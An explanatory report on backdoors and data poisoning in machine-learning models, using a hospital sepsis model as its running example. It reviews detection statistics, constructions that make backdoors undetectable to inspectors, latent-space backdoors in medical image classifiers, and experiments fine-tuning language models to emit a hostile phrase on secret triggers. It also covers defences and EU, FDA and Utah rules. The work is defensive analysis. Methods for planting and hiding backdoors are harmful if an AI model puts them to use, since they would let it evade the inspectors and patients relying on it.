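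The sepsis consortium could plant 20 backdoors of the kinds it fears, with common drugs, combinations of test results and codes in the notes as triggers. The searchers should have the same time, tools and access that they will have for the real model. If they find 16 of the 20, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 94%. The estimate applies only to backdoors like the ones the consortium thought of planting.

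### How to read a clean scan

Suppose a hospital believes, before scanning, that a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. The scanner detects 80% of backdoors and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is

(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

The clean scan has cut the risk to about a fifth of what it was. The remaining risk ranges from about 0.5% if the true detection rate is 56% to about 0.06% if it is 94%. The initial 1% risk is a guess, since nobody knows how many models in circulation contain backdoors.

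The scanner would correctly flag 0.8% of all models and wrongly flag 4.95%, so a flagged model has only about a 14% chance of being backdoored. This is a good reason to prefer scanners that recover a trigger, because testers can then check an alarm by trying the trigger on the model.

The 0.2% figure applies only to the kinds of backdoor used to measure the 80% detection rate. Suppose half of the original 1% risk comes from backdoors triggered by fixed strings, which the scanner detects 80% of the time, and half from backdoors triggered by ordinary medical circumstances, which it flags no more often than it flags clean models. The risk after a clean scan is then about 0.6%. If the attacker knows the scanner and would only use a backdoor it can't detect, the risk is still 1%.

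A second scanner helps if it looks for something different. Two independent scanners that each detect 80% of backdoors would together miss 4%, and two clean results would reduce the risk to about 0.04%. But if both rely on the model reproducing its poisoned data, both will probably miss a backdoor whose data the model doesn't reproduce.

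## Can a backdoor be made impossible to find?

Some backdoors can probably be made impossible to find in practice, even with better scanners. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that finding them would require solving problems that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. Better scanners might still find other backdoors that current ones miss.

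The attacker in their paper trains the model, rather than poisoning somebody else's data. In their example, a bank hires a company to build a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well on the bank's held-out tests, but the company can tell any applicant how to change the last few digits of the requested amount to get the loan approved. The company sells this as a service.

### A signature as the trigger

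One of their constructions uses the digital signatures described earlier, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone with the public key can check. The company adds a small signature checker to the finished model. The checker treats most of each input as a message and the least significant digits as a signature, and it overrides the model's answer only if the signature is valid.

Someone who can only send queries to the model can't find even one input on which it differs from the original, because doing so would require forging a signature. The backdoor works in any classifier. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography needs the same assumption. Catching one fraudulent application doesn't help the bank recognise the next, because each signature is valid for only one message.

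The input has to be large enough to hide a signature. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, or about 155 decimal digits. A short table of laboratory results has no room for that, but a scan or a long clinical note does.

The proof doesn't show that the backdoor is hidden from someone with white-box access, who may recognise the checker and remove it. A hospital that can use a model only through the supplier's interface can't do this.

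### Hiding the secret in random numbers

Their other result covers observers who can see all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to simple networks with one hidden layer. In one type, called random Fourier features, the model's answer is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but chooses random numbers that contain a faint pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the answer.

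Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers rely on similar problems. For a network with a different kind of hidden unit, the proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

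This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature-based one. The company adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can find the key by subtracting the original from the changed version.

The backdoor may also give the company little power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the backdoor. The key provides no advantage because the model is already so easy to fool.

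The proofs also hold only if their assumptions do. The hardness of sparse PCA follows from the planted clique conjecture, which concerns finding a small group of people who all know each other in a large, otherwise random social network. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026), decades of effort have produced no efficient method for groups much smaller than the square root of the network's size. Lattice problems came under new scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers with results found by an internal version of Claude. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one describes a new quantum attack that would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

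### From simple networks to medical images

Three papers from 2026 move closer to the networks people use, with weaker guarantees as the models become more realistic.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove their result for deep networks that take whole numbers as inputs. The first layer must be random, stay fixed during training and compress n input values into m, and the later layers must respond smoothly to changes. The company knows a secret change that it can add to any input, altering the record heavily but the output barely. Without the secret, it is computationally hard to find any two inputs that differ this much but give almost the same output.

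Even with unlimited computing power, an inspector could do only slightly better than guessing whether the company planted the secret. If the layer compresses n values into m, the inspector's advantage over guessing scales roughly as √(m/n). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 1% when the layer compresses 10,000 values into one.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put backdoors into trained image classifiers by adding a faint pattern to the weights and covering it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 93.5% to 99.6% across three architectures. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The paper's proof, based on sparse PCA, shows that an efficient inspector can't distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with the same kind of noise added. The proof doesn't rule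 out detecting the noise itself. A hospital could therefore reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights, though this would also reject some harmless models.

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) build a backdoor from what a network has already learned instead of adding an unrelated pattern. A network that can tell two classes apart already has a direction in its latent space (its internal representation of inputs) that leads from one class to the other. They find this direction, strengthen it by editing the weights near the output, and then search for a faint change to the image that moves its representation in that direction.

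The tests used CIFAR-10 and three medical image collections. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to label melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, as dermatofibromas, which are harmless growths. With a Vision Transformer, a type of image model, the trigger succeeded 97% of the time on the backdoored model and 52% of the time on the clean one, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the effect. For one pair of blood-cell types, the success rate rose from 0% on the clean model to 89% on the backdoored one.

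Neural Cleanse, the patch-searching scanner from the previous section, detected none of the 16 backdoors. Other defences sometimes weakened them. In one test, limiting the size of the weights cut the trigger's success rate from 88% to 35%, but in most tests the trigger still worked more than 70% of the time.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but have not proved it, because nobody can describe mathematically what the weights of an ordinary trained network should look like. They also assume that the defender can't train clean models for comparison, but the sepsis consortium can easily do so.

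| Construction | Models | What the inspector sees | Basis for undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any classifier | Answers to queries | Proof, if one-way functions exist |
| Random features | One hidden layer | All weights and training data | Proof, if lattice problems or planted clique are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All weights | Proof that holds even against unlimited computing power |
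| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All weights | Proof, but only in comparison with a noisy clean model |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All weights | Conjecture and experiments |

### Why a data poisoner can't do the same

In all five constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko asks whether someone who controls only the data could plant a backdoor whose rule is equally hard to recover. Such an attacker cannot do so if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. A "label" here can also be the response a language model learns to give.

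The rule, V, says which inputs are triggers, so V(x) is 1 for a trigger and 0 for anything else. The proof is short:

1. The attacker takes a sample S of inputs, labels each according to V, and trains a model on the result.
2. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on most new triggers and on few other inputs. Checking whether the model misbehaves on x is therefore a good way to predict V(x), even for inputs that were not in S. Training has learned the rule.
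3. A defender with an equally large labelled sample from the same source can run the same training. Nothing else in the procedure depended on V, so the defender's copy is as likely to succeed as the attacker's.
4. Any rule that an attacker can install this way is therefore one that the defender can learn from the same number of examples. If no efficient method can learn a rule, no efficient poisoning attack can install it.

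The defender's reconstruction is h(x) = B(Train(S), x), where B is 1 if the model misbehaves on x and 0 if it doesn't. If the attacker's method typically misses 5% of triggers and reacts to 2% of other inputs, so does the defender's version.

A secret key doesn't help the poisoner. If the key is in the prompt, a defender with white-box access can read it. Otherwise, the key can affect the weights only through the labels, and the same proof applies. The argument also covers poisoned comparisons between better and worse answers, provided the attacker could compute them efficiently from labelled examples.

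### Testing the theorem on language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The secret rule multiplied each number by a weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended on a single secret position in the list. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker fine-tuned a model to produce a fixed hostile phrase whenever the input was a trigger, and the defender fine-tuned another copy to classify whether an input was a trigger. Each had 10,000 triggers to learn from. The table shows how accurately each model separated new triggers from other inputs, where guessing would score 50%.

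| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Both rules were secret, but the attacker could install only the easy one with ordinary fine-tuning, and the defender recovered it almost as well as the attacker had planted it. The hard rule is related to a real cryptographic problem, though 16 numbers are too few for cryptographic security. Another method of installing the hard rule might have worked.

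The pattern was the same for three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words as triggers. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. The attacker and a defender with correct labels also needed similar numbers of examples in the previous section's experiment where several strings had to appear together, however many strings the rule required.

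### What the defender still needs

The theorem assumes the defender already has a labelled sample, but collecting one may be the hardest part. If one patient in 10,000 has the trigger, finding 100 triggered records in ordinary use would require checking about a million patients. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access doesn't by itself provide representative examples, and that an attacker can deliberately make triggers rare.

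The defender must also recognise when the backdoor has acted. This was simple in the experiments, where the model produced a fixed phrase. A backdoored sepsis model would recommend no alert, as it does for most patients. Investigators would have to guess which missed cases came from the backdoor, so some of their labels would be wrong. Kaneko gives a separate bound for efficiently learnable rules, in which random label errors at rate η multiply the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2η)². That is about 2.8 times as many if 20% of labels are wrong and 25 times as many if 40% are.

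An attacker may not need a general rule. With the hard rule, the models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so many of the memorised triggers would work if the attacker used them again. An attacker could therefore plant a list of unrelated triggers, and a hospital that discovered one would learn little about the others.

The theorem doesn't cover training inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret, so it doesn't apply to many clean-label attacks, such as the altered frog photographs described earlier. It also requires the training triggers to come from the same source as the later ones, whereas Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks used weak triggers in training and full ones afterwards. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack of either kind that makes a rule cryptographically hard to recover, but the theorem doesn't exclude one.

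The theorem also doesn't cover secrets placed directly in the weights or in the training randomness, or backdoors that consult an outside service. It applies only to reconstructing the rule when examples are available, and doesn't give a defender a way to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. The methods only need to query the model, so a pattern hidden in its weights doesn't affect them.

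The simplest case is a model that predicts a score that is close to a linear function of the inputs. The defender wants the score for a particular patient but doesn't trust the model's answer there, so they pick two random points on a line through the patient's record, ask the model to score those, and extend the line through the two scores back to the patient.

Suppose the two points are 4 and 6 units from the patient, and the model gives them scores of 20 and 26. The score rises by 3 per unit, so the patient's score should be 20 − 4 × 3 = 8, regardless of the score the model gives the patient directly. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median.

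The defender chooses the points so that each one, on its own, looks like a random input. A backdoored model must answer nearly all random inputs correctly to pass an ordinary accuracy test, so the attacker can't corrupt many of the answers.

Small errors grow, however. If the scores in the example were 21 and 25, each wrong by 1, the estimate would be 13 instead of 8. The general guarantee allows errors to grow by a factor of 20 times the number of inputs, or 600 for 30 measurements. Guaranteeing a score to within 5 points would then require the model to be within about 0.008 points of the true score for most patients. Another version of the guarantee reduces this growth if the noise in the true scores is not malicious.

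The researchers also have methods for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For the yes-or-no functions, they use the suspect model only to find which combinations of features matter. They then build a new model by estimating each combination's importance from trusted data, so it no longer depends on the attacker's choices.

These proofs assume that the true answers follow a simple mathematical form and that the inputs are spread evenly over the possible values. Real patients' measurements cluster and depend on each other, so the sepsis consortium couldn't rely on the guarantee. It would also have little need for it, since it can train a clean model itself.

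Adding random noise to the patient's record and averaging the model's answers requires fewer assumptions about the task. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can neutralise a backdoor if its trigger makes only a small change to the record. But an attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a trigger that still works. An attacker who wants to harm one known patient can also corrupt the model's answers for all similar records, so that averaging gives the wrong answer.

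### Checking one patient at a time

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a clean model, receives a random input as the trigger, and produces a second model that gives a different answer for the trigger but agrees with the first on all but a tiny share ε of inputs. The defender gets either the clean model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must decide from the model's weights and the input whether that input sets off a backdoor.

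One strategy is to train many new models, each on the suspect model's answers to a random set of 2,000 inputs. If the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000, each set has at most a 20% chance of including a changed answer. The new models then vote on the input in question, and the defender rejects the input if the result differs from the suspect model's answer.

This works when 2,000 examples are enough to learn the task. Christiano and colleagues prove that any efficiently learnable class of models is efficiently defendable. With unlimited computing time, the defender wins almost every game if ε, the fraction of answers the backdoor changes, is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. For large neural networks, d is at least roughly proportional to the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, the guarantee would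 therefore cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one answer in a billion.

Defence can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives an answer at the end of each branch. If all combinations of features are equally likely, a branch with 20 questions handles only about one input in a million. A backdoor that changes very few answers usually needs a branch that long. In a tree with 1,000 branches, at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs reach such a branch, so the defender can count the questions and reject any input that needed too many.

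If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (a strong form of program scrambling) both exist, there is no efficient defence for general programs of reasonable size. An attacker can then scramble the clean and backdoored programs so thoroughly that the defender does hardly better than guessing. Bogdanov and colleagues consider backdoors based on such scrambling far from practical for now.

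The positive results depend on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose it freely, the clean and backdoored models could swap roles, and the defender could not tell them apart. In a hospital, an attacker would normally choose which drug or patient triggers the backdoor, so these results are more useful for designing checks than for certifying a model.

### The poisoner and the dishonest trainer

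Someone who can only tamper with data, such as the clerk or a corrupt hospital in the sepsis consortium, has no known way to plant a cryptographically protected backdoor. The clerk's backdoor may still be hard to find because its trigger is rare or looks ordinary. But with enough examples of the harm, investigators can learn a label-based rule as easily as the model did. A certificate can limit the clerk's influence even if investigators never find the rule.

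The random-features backdoor would pass an audit confirming that the trainer used the right algorithm and data, because a dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers. Verified training therefore has to cover those numbers too. The customer could supply them, or several parties could generate them together. Choi and colleagues' rule, which computes the random seed from the training data, would also leave the trainer very little freedom to choose them.

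The consortium can avoid the problem by training its own sepsis model with random numbers that all the hospitals can check. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded language model faces both kinds of attacker. Its own staff could poison the fine-tuning data, and the company that made the original model controlled that model's weights and the randomness used to train it.

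## What evidence about poisoning do laws and standards require?

The sepsis consortium could give a regulator a training run that anyone can repeat, a measured detection rate for its trigger searches, and certificates that cover a corrupt hospital. The European and US rules that would apply to it require much less. Some mention data poisoning and call for developers to act against it, but they don't specify how strong an attack the model must withstand.

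### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. To address poisoning, paragraph 5 (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires developers to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data or on pretrained components. Covering pretrained components is useful because a hospital's own certificates don't cover the language model it downloads.

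The paragraph contains no numbers. Under paragraph 3, developers must declare a model's accuracy in its instructions for use, but they don't have to declare how much poisoned data it can tolerate. Paragraph 2 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Paragraph 5 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that fits an outside intruder better than the clerk, whose job is to edit records. A company that plants a backdoor in its own model isn't a third party. A court might decide that a clerk who falsifies records acts without authority, and the sentence about data poisoning isn't explicitly limited to outsiders. Still, a supplier could leave insiders out of its threat model and argue that it had complied, although Abtahi and colleagues consider insiders the main threat in health care.

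The Act also requires developers to describe the origin of their training data in the technical documentation. Developers assess their own compliance for most of the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. An outside body usually has to assess the riskier products under Annex I, which covers products that already have EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The EU has postponed these duties, so developers have time to prepare. The duties will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

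Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, requires adversarial testing to find large-scale risks, but a backdoor that responds to one drug might not count as a large-scale risk.

### The standard that is supposed to fill the gap

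EU laws often leave technical detail to standards bodies. If the Commission accepts a standard as harmonised, the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement. The candidate standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated for comment in May 2026.

The draft is more specific than the Act. It requires developers to identify threats (clause 8), choose measures against data poisoning (10.1), test the system's resistance to poisoning (11.4), apply acceptance criteria (11.9) and document the results (12.6). Its definition of data poisoning is adapted from the draft international standard ISO/IEC 27090. The definition also includes tampering with data that a model looks up while in use, which none of the certificates for training data covers.

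The draft probably doesn't set detailed thresholds. Its contents list shows that the clause on poisoning tests takes up less than a page and the acceptance criteria share a page with four other headings. That leaves little room for criteria that suit laboratory results, scans and language models alike. The clause on what testers should assume an attacker knows (11.5.4) comes under adversarial testing, though it matters just as much for poisoning tests.

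If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, developers may use another measure and justify it in their documentation. The standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, according to its introduction.

CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) lists the draft standard as not harmonised, so following it doesn't yet create a presumption of compliance. The same is true of EN 18286, the companion standard on quality management, although CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the formal vote on it closed in June.

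ETSI's published standard *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems that developers intend to deploy. It covers every kind of AI in 16 pages, so it is unlikely to specify how many false records a sepsis model should withstand.

### What US device reviewers ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning as a threat, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA also issued final guidance on device security in general, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026).

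Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes the final guidance's recommendations as non-binding. But the law requires makers of "cyber devices" to include some security information in their submissions, as 24x7's *FDA Finalizes Medical Device Cybersecurity Premarket Guidance* explains. Cyber devices are generally devices with software that connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack.

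The best evidence that a regulator examines poisoning comes from a law firm. In Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, lawyers who work on FDA submissions report a dramatic increase in the agency's questions about AI security, including data poisoning. The FDA has asked these questions even about products whose only connection is a USB port, which makes sense because poison can enter during training, before the device is connected to anything. However, the firm doesn't name a device or describe the answers that satisfied reviewers.

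Hogan Lovells says a submission should contain a risk management report, a threat model that addresses AI, and results from penetration and fuzz testing. Penetration testers try to break into a system, and fuzz testers feed it malformed inputs to see whether it fails. Both methods find software faults, but a backdoored model can run on faultless software, and a valid patient record can trigger the backdoor, so the model could pass both tests.

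The FDA recommends protective measures including hashes of the training data, anomaly detection and differential privacy. Each can help, but how much depends on details that a checklist leaves out. A reviewer would need to ask who could edit the records before they were hashed, and how many replaced records the differential privacy guarantee covers at the chosen ε.

Abtahi and colleagues criticise the FDA's framework for concentrating on performance drift, the gradual decline of a model as patients and practices change. They want developers to test resistance to poisoning before a device goes on sale. The reviewers' questions that Hogan Lovells describes suggest that practice has moved somewhat in this direction, but they do not amount to a required test with a known pass mark.

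### NIST and defence

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning requires nothing from developers, but it gives them a vocabulary for describing an attacker's goals, knowledge and access, which make up most of a threat model. NIST also warns that many defences rest on experience rather than proof, so a regulator can't simply order suppliers to use a method that works.

Military rules are stricter about adversaries in one respect. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires realistic testing of autonomous weapon systems against adversaries who adapt. But the directive covers only weapons, not models that just advise a commander, and it sets no limit on poisoned training data.

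TrojAI, the intelligence research programme described earlier, came closer to a real test for poison, but no supplier had to pass it.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health began issuing initial prescriptions for acne in Utah. The pilot shows what a regulator can learn by having doctors review a system's decisions during its rollout.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months. Under clause 3(E), the agreement does not endorse or approve the company's technology, so it isn't a certificate even in the ordinary sense.

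The cybersecurity clause, 6(F), requires mechanisms to check the integrity of software and information, as well as protection against data leaks, but it doesn't mention poisoning. Clause 6(B)(3) bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm, which gives it a financial reason to look for faults that the state hasn't listed.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of review. In the first, two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, the AI prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. To advance, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events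 and the state's written approval.

Suppose a backdoor responds to a feature that one patient in 1,000 has. The chance that at least one such patient appears during full review is

- among the first 100 patients: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%
- among the first 500 patients: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If the third stage then covers 10,000 patients, about ten will have the feature. A 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but on average nine of the ten prescriptions would get no routine review.

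Physicians could review a case that triggered a backdoor without recognising it. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). At 96%, physicians would disagree with 20 recommendations in 500, and the 95% target allows 25. A backdoor that caused five more bad prescriptions could therefore go unnoticed unless somebody saw that those five patients had something in common. The experiments on automation bias suggest that physicians may also agree too readily if they see the AI's choice before making their own.

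The task is even easier for an attacker who controls the trigger, such as a mark in a photograph. The attacker can wait until the third stage to use it, and then even a perfect record in the first two stages is no evidence against the backdoor. If the company later retrains the model, the early reviews also provide little evidence about the new version.

Staged review is much better at finding faults that affect many patients. If poisoning made the system choose the wrong treatment for one patient in five, the first 100 cases would almost certainly reveal it. To improve its chances of catching rare triggers, the state could have physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, and could sort disagreements by patient characteristics. It could also restart full review after each retraining.

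The pilot's best protection against poisoning is probably its narrow scope. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. A backdoor could make it choose the wrong cream or fail to refer someone to a doctor, but couldn't make it produce a dangerous prescription. Abtahi and colleagues similarly recommend constrained designs because a model with fewer possible outputs is easier to check.

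An earlier Utah pilot has higher stakes because its AI, from the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains a nearly identical cybersecurity clause and requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal recommendations in the first five months. The sample was small and the company's own physicians did the reviewing, though the state has started an independent review. Because physicians disagreed with the other 9%, a few triggered errors would be even harder to pick out.

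Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to stop the Doctronic pilot. State officials replied that they consult medical specialists, public health experts and regulators about each health-care agreement, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. Those people can judge whether a prescription is sensible, but they wouldn't necessarily know how to look for a backdoor.

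It is unsettled whether the acne system also needs federal review. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke points out that a state can't waive federal requirements and asks whether the system is a medical device. If it is, the company may have to answer the FDA's questions about poisoning as well.

The table compares these rules.

| Rule | Threat model | Numerical limit | Data records | Who checks |
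|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, with the attacker left open | None for poisoning | Origin of training data | The developer, or an outside body for riskier medical devices |
| FDA guidance | Expected, including AI threats | None for poisoning | Hashes recommended | FDA reviewers |
| NIST taxonomy | Supplies the vocabulary | None | None required | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
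| Utah acne pilot | Plan for identified and potential risks | 95% agreement with physicians | Integrity checks on information | Physicians and the state |

### Should a regulator demand proof?

One argument against demanding proof is that it would keep useful models away from patients. In Wang and Feizi's ImageNet tests, voting among 16 models reduced accuracy by about two-thirds, and the guarantees for free text cover very few words. Requiring such certificates would exclude almost every language model that writes clinical advice. Patients would certainly lose the benefits of these models, whereas the attacks that Abtahi and colleagues describe are still hypothetical.

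Many lawyers would also object to a single standard for every use. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for adjusting controls, including cybersecurity, in proportion to risk. Under that approach, an acne app that recommends creams from a short list would need less evidence about poisoning than a model that decides when to withhold sepsis alerts.

But documents can also create unwarranted confidence. A supplier could truthfully report a threat model, hashed training data, differential privacy and a clean penetration test while the clerk's 50 false records were still in the training data, and none of this evidence would limit their effect. If hospital staff stopped checking because of these documents, the hospital might be safer without them.

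The case against mandatory proofs is convincing for language models but much weaker for the sepsis model, since its developers can train one small model per hospital and count the votes. Regulators could also require suppliers to report numbers without setting a pass mark. The AI Act already makes developers declare accuracy, and the same declaration could include the assumed number of false records or corrupt sources, the certified accuracy against them, and the share of planted backdoors that the supplier's tests found. A supplier with no certificate could still sell the model but would write "none" in the declaration, so the hospital would know this before buying.

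The European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health data among the 27 EU countries, offers an early chance to try this. The Commission must adopt its detailed rules by March 2027, and Abtahi and colleagues warn that three to five compromised countries could poison models trained through it. If each country trained its own model and 19 of the 27 models voted for an alert, five compromised countries could not overturn the result, because the vote would still be at least 14 to 13. The rules could require developers to report how often at least 19 models agree.
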